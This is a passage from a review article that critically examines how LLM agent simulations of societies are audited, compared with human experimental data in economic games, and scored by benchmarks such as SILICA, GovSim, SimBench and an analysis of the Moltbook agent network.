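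Some critics would use simulations only to suggest hypotheses, because even a robust result about agents is not evidence about people. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers already use simulations to test policies, and propose stricter audits for stronger claims, with modest checks for studies that explore an idea, more for those that explain a mechanism, and the most for those that recommend a policy. This is a sensible response to current practice, but it doesn't refute the objection, because agents could cooperate under every format for reasons unrelated to why people do. Ye and colleagues accept that claims about humans also need evidence from humans.

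The number of simulations required is a more practical problem. With just two options for each of the 13 TRAILS dimensions, there are 8,192 combinations, or about 246,000 simulations at 30 runs each. Changing one dimension at a time takes 14 conditions, or 420 runs. Ye and colleagues suggest reducing this further by testing only the features most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones were left out. They also accommodate critics who fear that early standards will freeze the field's methods by describing TRAILS as a vocabulary to revise, not a fixed checklist.

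*ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed format for documenting such simulations, includes a test with 8 conditions instead of all 64 possible combinations. Omitting one item from the specification changed the outcome qualitatively, so even a small test can find serious problems. However, changing one feature at a time cannot reveal effects that appear only when two features change together.

### Seven choices at once

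Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* by randomly varying seven settings across 595 runs of a simulated social network. They changed the language model, the number of agents (from 64 to 4,096), the shape of the network, whether neighbours started with similar opinions, the mix of personas, whether agents saw their own survey answers, and whether one well-connected account posted biased news. Most runs used small models further trained on social media posts.

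The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters most. It explained 27% of the variation in how easily a classifier could recognise the posts as machine-written, and 9% of the variation in how far agreement rose or fell. Agreement fell in 83% of runs with one model and 36% with another. But other settings sometimes mattered almost as much. Whether agents saw their own survey answers explained 26% of the variation in how recognisable the posts were, probably because agents that saw their answers kept writing about the survey topic. The biased news account had no measurable effect, perhaps because a single account was too weak a signal or because the network's shape limited how far its posts spread.

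The effects of some settings did depend on other settings. Agreement among Qwen agents fell by about 11 points on average when they couldn't see their own survey answers, but barely changed when they could. The same setting made no difference to agents on Minitaur, a version of Llama trained on human behaviour. Seeing the answers also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in groups of 1,024 or more, so a researcher who tested 64 agents would have missed this effect.

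The results also depended on the extra training. Without it, Qwen agents started in complete agreement on two of the three survey questions, despite having different demographic personas. A strong model prior could explain this, but so could a weak one, because the program recorded only each agent's most likely answer. If every agent leaned 60 to 40 towards yes, the survey would still show complete agreement.

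TRAILS does not cover measurement, which Ye and colleagues leave to a later stage of evaluation. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found that measurement can matter as much as the simulation itself. When their survey asked the simulated population to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, Trump received 48% when his name came first and 15% when Harris's did. A researcher who switched the order of the names between two surveys could record a 33-point swing even if no agent had read any posts.

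## How closely do agent groups match human groups?

A result can pass every audit and still be wrong about people. One way to check is to compare it with a *human anchor*, a published measurement of human behaviour that the simulated population is meant to match. If the population doesn't match it, that is a good reason not to draw conclusions about people from the result.

### Four games and their human results

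SILICA, the study in which Bin Tareaf shuffled the lists of names, covers four kinds of game besides the naming game.

| Game | Rules | Human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Two agents play ten rounds, with the payoffs that Ye and colleagues used | People cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, and less in later rounds |
| Public goods | Four agents get 20 points each per round, for ten rounds, and choose how much to put into a shared pot | People put in about 50% in the first round and 15% in the last |
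| Bargaining | In the ultimatum game, one agent offers a share of 100 points and the other can refuse; in the dictator game, the other cannot refuse; in the trust game, one agent sends money and the other decides how much to return | Ultimatum offers average 40%, and people refuse 16% of them; dictators give 28%; in the trust game, people send 50% and return 37% |
| 11–20 | Two agents each ask for a number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other | The whole distribution of answers, of which 17 is the most common |

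In the public-goods game, every point put in the pot returns 0.4 points to each of the four players. A player who puts in a point therefore loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. Each player starts the round with 20 points and ends with 32 if everyone puts in everything, or 20 if nobody puts in anything.

Bin Tareaf ran the games on twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download), using one consumer graphics card. These games and the naming game totalled 9,115 runs.

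### What counts as a match

When a study finds no significant difference between agents and people, it may have had too few runs to detect one. *Equivalence testing* requires evidence that the two are alike. The researcher decides in advance on a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. The agents count as matching people only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

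The margin for ultimatum offers is five percentage points either side of the human average of 40%. Suppose a model's offers average 42%. The model passes if the interval for the difference runs from 0 to 4 points but fails if it runs from −3 to 7 points, even though the average is the same and an ordinary test would find no significant difference. The margin is seven points for the trust game and ten for public-goods contributions. All of these tests treat the human average as exact when it is also uncertain, which makes them too lenient for some anchors and too strict for others.

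### Agents match the first round and miss the last

Eleven models had enough data for the public-goods game. Eight of them matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. The table gives average contributions for six of the models.

| Players | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People (anchor) | 50% | 15% |
| Conditional cooperators (a script) | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
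| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

Contributions ended higher than they started for seven of the eleven models and stayed the same for three. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, and they started far below the human figure.

Agents choose their first contribution before seeing what anyone else does, so the first round measures the model's prior. The match with human groups disappears in later rounds, when agents can react to one another, and those are the rounds that matter for emergence. Even the first-round match is modest. Half is an obvious amount to give, and Qwen3-14B gave half in practically every run. Qwen2.5-7B is right at the edge of the ten-point margin. Under the five-point margin used for ultimatum offers, only about half of the eight models would pass.

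A simple rule does better. *Conditional cooperators* give more when others give more, a pattern that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr found in many people in 2001. When Bin Tareaf ran a script that played this way in the same game, contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Contributions will decline like this if each player gives slightly less than the others did. If everyone gave 81% of the previous round's average, for example, contributions would fall from 48% to about 7% over nine steps. The script's success is unsurprising, because researchers developed the rule by studying people in this kind of game. But Taillandier and colleagues asked that a language model explain something a minimal script does not, and in this game the script explains more than the language model does.

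In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no model fell inside the human range. Ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time, and two cooperated at most 7% of the time. A script that tends to repeat choices that have worked before cooperated 42% of the time, which is inside the range. However, it did not reproduce the decline in the public-goods game.

Only one of twelve models matched people's offers in the ultimatum game, and none matched the amounts people give in the dictator game. Seven models offered between 47% and 51%, close to an equal split, whereas people keep a little more for themselves.

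The closest resemblance was in the 11–20 game, where Bin Tareaf compared whole distributions of answers. Qwen3-32B's answers would have to move by about 0.6 points on average to match the human distribution, and those of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, by 5.7 points. The two sizes in between also fit the pattern of larger models being closer to people, but the pattern did not hold in the first round of the public-goods game, where Qwen3-14B matched the human average and Qwen3-32B missed it by 35 points.

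### Paying to punish

In a second version of the public-goods game, agents could pay one point to punish another player, who then lost three. In a human experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2000), this option raised contributions. Among the agents, it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84), and did not change in the two models that never punished.

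Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. That is probably right for the models with large drops, but the comparison is not quite fair, because punishment helps most when contributions are falling, and in most of these models they were not. Several were already close to 100%, which left little room for an increase. The correlation also rests on only eleven models, seven of them from the Qwen series.

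### Changing the payoffs to test for recall

To test for data leakage, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer profitable. In the ordinary ultimatum game, refusing an offer pays nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third of the sum. In the altered version, refusing pays 40 points. An agent that maximises its payoff should refuse anything below 40, while one that copies the usual human behaviour would accept offers in the thirties.

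At first, the responders rarely had to make that choice. The proposers ran on the same model as the responders, and with seven of the nine models they never offered between 30 and 40 points. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposers with a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points and found the boundary between the offers each model refused and those it accepted.

| What happened to the boundary when refusing paid 40 | Models |
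|---|---|
| It moved to where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| There was no clear boundary | 3 |

The one clear success was R1-Distill, the only model in the study with special training in reasoning. (One of the models in the second row moved its boundary from 33 to 40, which is exactly what refusing pays, so the count may be slightly strict.)

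Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B's boundary at 30 the clearest case of a memorised human threshold. But this model had no boundary in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should have appeared first. Most of the other failures look more like inattention to payoffs than recall. For instance, Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

The Prisoner's Dilemma provides better evidence of recall. In its altered version, cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting at the end is standard textbook advice for the ordinary game, since the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only lost the agent points. Three of ten models defected in the last round of this version.

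Whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict how it behaved. This supports the objection that a model can recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge, although with twelve models only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

### How much the set-up mattered, and three tiers of claim

SILICA also includes perturbations like those of Ye and colleagues. Changing the presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing the design had one in 56 of 111. Some of the eight presentation effects were large. For example, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

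These figures suggest that changes in presentation have fairly little effect, but they depend on how one classifies the changes. Bin Tareaf counts moral language as a design change, whereas Ye and colleagues count it as presentation. The design changes also include an instruction to reason step by step, which lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points and would be hard to connect to anything in a human society. The study also ran each altered version of the repeated games only ten times and corrected for the number of tests, so it would have missed smaller effects.

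Bin Tareaf then grades each finding by the kind of claim it can support.

1. An *exploratory* finding holds in the standard version of the game for at least one model.
2. A *robust* finding also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change.
3. A *transferable* finding also passes the equivalence test, and its transcripts fit the mechanism known from human experiments.

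No finding counts as transferable, and only the formation of conventions in the naming game counts as robust. That finding rests on exactly three model families, the minimum for the robust tier. Two of them are Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, successive generations from the same company, so a stricter definition that counted them as one family would leave no finding above the exploratory tier. The analysis plan that Bin Tareaf deposited about three hours before the first run included the equivalence margins but not the tiers, so knowledge of the results could have influenced the boundaries between tiers.

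The models are a more serious limit. All twelve are small, four ran in a compressed form that stores their weights less precisely, and R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. The results do not show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would behave. Bin Tareaf also worked alone, without an independent analyst, but has released the code and all the run records.

The anchors are limited too, because they come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. Ultimatum offers differ considerably between cultures, so a model that misses an anchor may still resemble people somewhere else. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) likewise want researchers to measure realism in the setting for which they fitted their agents, and to report it alongside their findings. They trained a small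 Llama model to imitate users of the social network X, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely its replies matched the wording of real ones. Training raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 in English but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German, so a realism score from one language would have been misleading for the other.

### The same curve from different players

SILICA mostly compares averages, and agents can match an average while behaving quite unlike people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested this on three levels in their Prisoner's Dilemma, with 625 players on a grid and 604 on an irregular network. They called the two options GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. The Llama 4 agents roughly reproduced how cooperation changed over time, but not how individuals differed or how they responded to their neighbours.

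To judge the individual differences, the researchers compared the agents with a null model in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average. They measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to match the human distribution. On the irregular network, the shift was 7.4 percentage points for the random players and 9.1 for the language-model agents. When the researchers rewired the grid every round, the figures were 12.5 and 13.6. The agents came closer than the random players only on the rewired irregular network (10.9 against 12.6). So in two of these three conditions, identical random players matched the variation among people more closely than the agents did.

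How agents respond to their neighbours matters most for predicting the effect of a policy. On the grid, the probability that an agent would cooperate again after just cooperating typically differed from the human probability by about 40 percentage points. Among agents that had just defected, the response to cooperative neighbours ran in the opposite direction from the human one. If a policy made some players more cooperative, these agents and real people would react differently, however well the original curves agreed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues think a match between averages may still help forecast the behaviour of a similar group under similar conditions.

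Maini and colleagues found a comparable gap in the guessing game that Riedl used, after matching their agents to 18 human sessions with the same group sizes and hidden numbers. When groups of two or three learned only whether their total was too high or too low, the best DeepSeek model needed fewer rounds than people did, averaging 6.7 compared with 9.3. But human groups got faster from one game to the next, while the agents improved little or not at all. The agents also overreacted. When feedback included the size of the error and the total was 10 too high, human groups lowered it by about 8 and agent groups by about 14.

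### Replicate first, then predict

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) first add components to an agent until it reproduces the human data from a known experiment. They then use the same agent to predict the result of an experiment that the original researchers did not run. Each component is a question that the model, GPT-4o, has to answer before it acts.

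The simulation started from a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues. One player saw another keep all of their money and could pay to punish them. A newcomer, who knew whether the first player had punished, then decided how much money to entrust to that player. People trusted punishers more. In the simulation, agents without personas punished every time, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. When agents had personas, newcomers trusted punishers and non-punishers equally until a further question made them consider what kind of person the first player was.

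With both components, newcomers sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to the others, compared with 62% and 45% among people. Cross and colleagues count an agent as validated if the effect has the same direction as in people and is statistically significant, so the agents' smaller effect passes. The amount sent to punishers would fail SILICA's seven-point margin for trust games because it is 12 points too low. With enough runs, even a tiny effect in the right direction becomes significant, but extra runs will not help an effect of the wrong size pass an equivalence test. The agents also varied much less than people, with standard deviations of 13 to 16 points against about 38.

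The researchers also tried to replicate a 2014 public-goods experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, in which players could gossip about one another and, in one condition, vote to exclude someone. The same agents reproduced three of its six main effects. When Cross and colleagues added a question about the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings, the agents reproduced five. The improvement partly reflects fitting the agents to the known result, because contributions fall in such games when players see that keeping their money earns them more, and the added question directed agents to consider their earnings. The extended agents still reproduced both findings from the punishment experiment, which makes it less likely that the researchers had tailored them to a single game.

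The predictions are a better test because the researchers could not adjust the agents to fit them. In the simulation, 64.8% of agents punished when others would learn of it and 48.9% when nobody would. A discussion before each round raised contributions by about 7%. Cross and colleagues had not tested either prediction on people. Getting only the directions right would not be very impressive, since earlier research had already found that people behave more generously when observed, and that research is probably in GPT-4o's training data. The sizes of the effects are riskier predictions, but they are less certain than the tests suggest, at least in the public-goods experiment, where the analysis counts 120 agents separately even though they came from only five runs.

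### A human baseline for conversation

Economic games produce numbers that are easy to compare, but many simulated societies consist mainly of talk. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players improvise a story together. The researchers measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games. They then had language models play seven of those games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. The simulated games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns.

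The agent groups were less creative and more cohesive than the human groups, and simple persona prompts did not remove the difference. The researchers call these results preliminary, and seven games is a small sample. It is also unclear how much of the difference is social. If one model writes for every character, their similar wording could raise a text-based measure of cohesion even if the characters ignored one another. Using a different model for each character would help separate shared style from group cohesion.

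### When people are the wrong comparison

Resemblance to people is the wrong standard when a study is about populations of AI agents themselves. Agents that keep contributing to a shared pot fail SILICA's test, but their owner may be pleased with that behaviour. Steady cooperation among trading agents, however, could amount to a cartel. Comparing agents with human averages can't show whether either outcome is acceptable.

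In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) call for a "sociology of machines" that does not take human-centred theories for granted. They want researchers to study how the knowledge and values agents bring from training combine with their situation. This is close to the problem of separating a model's prior from the effects of interaction, and human data cannot solve that problem. Flint and colleagues, for example, did not need a human group to find that a population can reverse its members' preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe collective bias as apparently specific to language models, and compare their populations with human ones only "where appropriate".

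Agent populations also allow a comparison that is impossible with people. Researchers can restore agents to an earlier state, change or remove one message, and run the conversation again, whereas a person cannot go back to not having heard an argument. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that this gives an approximate answer to what would have happened otherwise. The answer is approximate because the model's random word choices also differ between replays, so researchers must run each version many times.

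Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, cannot be reduced to any one of them, and shapes what other agents do. The essay offers no test for this, but researchers could test the last condition by replacing the members of a population one at a time and checking whether newcomers adopt its convention, even after all the original members have gone. The convention would have to be one that the model rarely chooses on its own, because otherwise the newcomers might already favour it.

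Human data matter again when agents work among people. For example, a company whose agents negotiate with customers needs to know how customers respond to them, and it cannot learn that by having the agents negotiate with copies of themselves.

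## What do existing benchmarks measure, and why has none become the standard?

Results from different simulations would be easier to compare if researchers all used the same tests. SILICA is one candidate, and there are at least eight others, not counting Emergence World, which its makers call a platform rather than a benchmark. Some of these benchmarks score teams on the work they finish. Others score predictions of human answers, restraint in using a shared resource, movement on a grid, agreement in a debate, or activity on a live network of agents. Few include the comparison that was missing from the vote on the main street.

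### Teams with a job to do

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of agents in six settings. In four, the agents share a goal, such as writing software or building in Minecraft. The other two are bargaining and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are werewolves. Newer benchmarks of this kind, such as *AgentWorld* (2026), test collaboration on longer tasks.

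The scoring in MultiAgentBench has three parts.

1. The designers divide each task into milestones. A language model follows the run and notes which milestones the team reached and which agents contributed to each.
2. The finished work gets a task score, either from fixed rules (does the code run?) or from a language model with a marking scheme.
3. A language model rates the team's communication and planning out of five, and the average of the two is the coordination score.

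For the milestones, each agent's score is the share of all M milestones that it contributed to, and the team's score is the average over its N agents:

team score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where n₁ is the number of milestones to which the first agent contributed. This formula penalises large teams. Suppose a task has ten milestones and exactly one agent contributes to each. A lone agent that reaches all ten scores 100%, while a team of five that also reaches all ten scores 20%. When Zhu and colleagues tried teams of one, three, five and seven on research proposals, this score fell as teams grew, and they put it down to the complexity of working together. Some of the fall, perhaps most of it, could come from the formula.

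The coordination score rose sharply between one agent and three, but a team that exchanges no messages automatically gets zero for communication, so a lone agent starts at a disadvantage. The task score rose more gradually and is better evidence that the extra agents helped, although larger teams presumably also used more computation.

A model can score high on coordination and still score close to zero on the task. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models (75 out of 100) but a task score of 0.21%.

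Zhu and colleagues also report "emergent social behaviors", based on descriptions of a handful of games. In Werewolf, for instance, the Seer can secretly check other players' identities, and the agent in this role sometimes kept its findings to itself. Human players have written a great deal about when the Seer should speak up, so the model may have learned the tactic from that writing. In the game the paper describes, the agent stayed silent too long and the villagers lost.

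### Predicting a population with one reply

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well a model predicts a group's answers to multiple-choice questions. It combines 20 existing datasets of human answers to moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion surveys. The participants came from more than 130 countries. The main test has 7,167 questions. Each prompt describes the group, and most models reply with a percentage for each option.

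The score depends on how many percentage points of the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into another, written d here:

S = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, even split))

Suppose 80% of people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train and 20% would not. An even split is 30 points away from that. A model that predicts 70% is 10 points off and scores 67, and one that predicts 100% is 20 points off and scores 33. A model that predicts 20% scores −100. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

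The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models are now old, so current ones may do better. A more lasting result may be that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinions were divided. This fits the narrow spread Wu and colleagues found in simulated populations.

SimBench uses one model reply to represent a whole group, so it has no population of agents, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out interaction. It also doesn't supply the villagers' private answers, because a model's forecast of how people would vote on the main street can differ from how twelve copies of that model would vote when each plays a villager.

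### A lake with 100 tons of fish

GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing a group. It gives five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can take 50 tons a month, or ten each, from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, fishing ends for good. A group survives if it avoids this for 12 months. Two other settings, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

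Each of the 15 models played five runs in each setting, for a total of 15 runs per model. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, surviving eight runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven (46.7%) and GPT-4 Turbo with six (40%). A single run separates each of these models from the next.

Piatti and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they removed the conversations for the four best models, and overuse of the resource rose by 22%. The silent agents still affected one another because they shared the lake and could see past catches. In the other, they asked models to choose a catch on their own, outside the game, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. This solo test is closer to a private poll, and its results predicted well how long each model's groups survived (R² = 0.92). That suggests much of the difference between groups comes from what a single agent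 can work out, but most models' groups collapsed in the first month or two, so the fit depends heavily on the few that lasted longer.

(The overuse figure needs some care too. The published formula compares each agent's catch with the sustainable catch for the whole group, so five agents that took 20 tons each would empty the lake without any recorded overuse. The researchers may have used each agent's share in practice.)

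A hand-written baseline would also make survival easier to interpret. If five scripts each take a tenth of the fish every month, they remove half the stock, and the remaining half doubles to replace it. The scripts survive every run at full efficiency without communicating. Survival therefore shows that agents used the lake sensibly, which they can do without an agreement.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces a newer version in which agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful and agents could not make laws, groups survived intact in 52.5% of runs across eight newer models. GPT-4o had a similar survival rate of 53.3% in 2024, but under different rules. Each of Rehm's agents needs seven units of fish per round and drops out when it runs short, and a group counts as intact only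 if no agent drops out this way. At least one agent remained at the end in 72.5% of the same runs.

### Getting on with strangers

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark designed for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, without a language model. Researchers train a population of agents in one of about 50 small game worlds, then test it there with partners it has never met. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The score is the trained agents' average reward.

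Agapiou and colleagues put the scores on a common scale by using random agents as a rough floor and agents trained directly on the test as a rough ceiling. Both sometimes failed as reference points. In one cooking scenario, the random agents beat all the others because they stayed out of the way of competent partners. In a game about collecting coins, they did so badly that every other agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. A random baseline can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and researchers can only tell by looking at what the agents did.

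The Concordia contest applied the same design to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that submitted agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to strike. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so teams could compete only on the program around it. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), agents averaged 0.43. Only five did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

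Both frameworks measure how well an agent copes with others it has not encountered before. This is useful to know before deploying the agent, but it is mostly a property of the individual agent, so a high score does not show that a convention or an institution formed.

### Swarms and debates

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents SwarmBench, which has five tasks modelled on animal groups: surrounding prey, switching a signal in unison, carrying food to a nest, flocking and pushing a heavy object. The agents move on a grid, see only the five-by-five block of squares around them and can send short messages to others nearby. Ruan and colleagues ran 13 models five times on each task. No model was best at every task, and only two ever moved the heavy object in the main version of the pushing task.

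On several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next move better than its view of the grid did. But the group's success was strongly related to measures of movement and only weakly related to features of the messages. Ruan and colleagues infer that the agents coordinate mainly by watching one another and their surroundings. They may be right, but the evidence is correlational. Running the tasks with messages switched off would test the inference directly.

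The main results compare models only with other models. Scores were generally highest on flocking, but it is hard to judge how good they are without a score for agents that move at random. A comparison with hand-written rules should also be possible, since Craig Reynolds published simple rules for simulated flocks in 1987.

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) measured how similar two agents' positions were after a debate. Both agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B. One was told to argue from evidence and the other from values, and a third agent moderated. They debated 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A program then converted each debater's final position into a vector and compared the directions of the two vectors. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means the same direction. Reza describes this as an "innate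 tendency" to seek consensus.

There is no figure for how similar the two positions were *before* the debate. Two short texts by the same model about the same topic may well score high on this measure, even if one is for and the other against. Comparing debaters from separate debates on the same topic would show how much of the 0.88 is due to the topic and the model. The difference between three and seven rounds is better evidence that the debate itself affects similarity, but it is only 0.012.

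Reza's other experiment has a proper comparison because it changed only the moderator's role. Two agents instructed to be contrary debated each other, and their final positions varied widely under a neutral moderator but were closer when the moderator was told to build consensus. The moderator therefore probably caused the shift.

The agents also rated their own confidence, empathy and mental effort. The evidence-driven agent consistently reported more effort, which Reza takes as a sign of a different style of reasoning. But one would also expect someone described as evidence-driven to report more effort, and Reza lists the reliance on self-reports as a limitation.

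### What each framework includes

The table covers the main published experiments with each framework. "Human data" means data on how people behave in the same task.

| Framework | Group-level outcome | No-interaction baseline | Human data | Repeated runs | Test for data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentBench | Yes | One-agent teams, in one setting | No | 100 different cases for each shared-goal task | No |
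| SimBench | Only a distribution of separate answers | Nothing interacts | Yes, 20 datasets | Nothing to run | No, though it discusses the risk |
| GovSim | Yes | A solo test, and runs without conversation | No | Five per setting | No |
| Concordia contest | Partly | No, a "rational agent" instead | No | 14 unpublished scenarios | Partly, through those scenarios |
| Melting Pot 2.0 | Partly | No, random agents instead | No | Three training runs | Partly, through unfamiliar partners |
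| SwarmBench | Yes | No | No | Five per task | No |
| Social Laboratory | Yes, for pairs | No | No | One debate per topic and length | No |
| Moltbook framework | Yes | Threads with one agent | No | One three-week record | No |

Only one framework includes human data, and its agents don't interact. The lack of human data matters less for MultiAgentBench and SwarmBench, which test what agents can do, than it would for a claim about society. The gaps in the baseline column matter for both purposes. More broadly, Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers simulating societies either give agents different starting traits or report only group outcomes, and that neither design isolates what interaction does to each agent.

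### 90,704 agents on Moltbook

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), in the last row of the table, is the most ambitious attempt to measure emergence outside the laboratory. Yee and Koh analysed a public archive of Moltbook, the social network for agents, covering 90,704 active agents and about 2.7 million interactions over three weeks from late January 2026. They scored roles, collaboration and the spread of information, and offer the results as baselines for later systems.

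**Roles.** Yee and Koh drew a network of who replied to or mentioned whom and described each agent by five numbers, such as how many others it addressed and how often it linked separate communities. A standard algorithm then sorted the agents into six clusters. The silhouette score measures the quality of this sorting by comparing each agent's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. It was 0.91, where 1 is perfect separation.

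This does not mean the agents had developed six distinct roles. One cluster contained 93.5% of them, nearly all with little activity, while the two smallest had eleven agents and one agent. Yee and Koh point out that the large, uniform cluster raises the score, which mainly reflects the gap between active agents and everyone else. A second algorithm produced noticeably different clusters. Many websites have a few busy members and many who hardly post, so a useful null model would keep each agent's level of activity and shuffle whom it replied to. If the six clusters still appeared, they would mostly reflect differences in how much agents post.

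**Diffusion.** To trace how information spread, Yee and Koh looked for sequences of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post containing each sequence as the source and every later one as an adoption. This gave 10,323 "cascades", 97% of them purely textual. They counted almost 8.6 million adoptions, about three times the number of interactions in the archive, because a single post can belong to many cascades.

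Two agents can write the same two words without either having read the other. They may be discussing the same topic, or running on the same model and sharing its favourite phrases. Yee and Koh say that they chose the minimum of two words to avoid chance matches on common pairs, but a minimum of two lets such pairs in. The sizes of the cascades are very uneven and follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Phrase counts in ordinary text are uneven too, so a similar curve might appear among agents that had never met. (The number of textual cascades is exactly 10,000, which suggests a cut-off somewhere in the procedure, and a cut-off could affect the exponent.)

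The results on repeated exposure are also hard to interpret. In one analysis, the chance of adopting a phrase rises from 0.8% with no exposures to about 9% with ten, and peaks at around 22 exposures. In another, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret both results as signs of saturation, but saturation would mean that later exposures add less, not that each one reduces adoption. The second result may arise because agents that see a phrase many times without using it are the least inclined to use it.

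To test for real spread, researchers would need to know whether agents that had seen a phrase used it more often than similar agents that had not. They could also give the same models the same topics, without letting them interact, and count the phrases they share. Yee and Koh can't run this second test because the archive doesn't record which model each agent ran on.

**Collaboration.** From about 60,000 technical discussions, Yee and Koh selected 164 that involved at least three agents and five comments, used a technical keyword and lasted at least half an hour. A program scored each discussion from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for containing code, 0.3 for comment quality (judged by length and emotional tone), 0.2 for tests and 0.2 for valid syntax. Eleven of the 164 reached 0.5, the threshold for success. Yee and Koh then compared the discussions with threads in which only one agent had posted, matched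 for community and number of comments.

The group discussions scored lower, with a Cohen's d of −0.88. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and a magnitude of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Yee and Koh call this gap a "severe coordination overhead" and invite designers of future systems to beat it.

Problem difficulty is one of several other possible explanations. An easy problem may get one good answer and no further discussion, while a hard one attracts more agents and runs for longer. Selecting discussions that lasted half an hour therefore probably selects hard problems, as Yee and Koh acknowledge. Matching on the number of comments doesn't correct for this, because an agent adding comments to its own post may be doing something else, such as presenting finished code.

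The score also measures code more than collaboration. A discussion without code can score at most 0.3, so it counts as a failure even if it solved the problem. Among the 164 discussions, the successful ones had more participants (21 on average, against 9 for the failures). This seems to contradict the idea that working in a group hurts performance, but there were only eleven successes, and having more participants also raises the chance that somebody posts code.

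Even the size of the deficit is uncertain. Each group discussion is compared with the average of up to five single-agent threads, and averages vary less than individual threads, which can make the effect size d larger in magnitude. The published t-statistic of −11.2 also doesn't match the description, since a d of −0.88 with two groups of 164 would give about −8.

The analysis also has no way to separate what the agents in the archive did on their own from what people told them to do. Moltbook's agents run on their owners' machines, and an owner could presumably tell an agent what to post. If many did, some of the phrases may have spread between people, and some of the busiest agents may have posted so often because their owners told them to.

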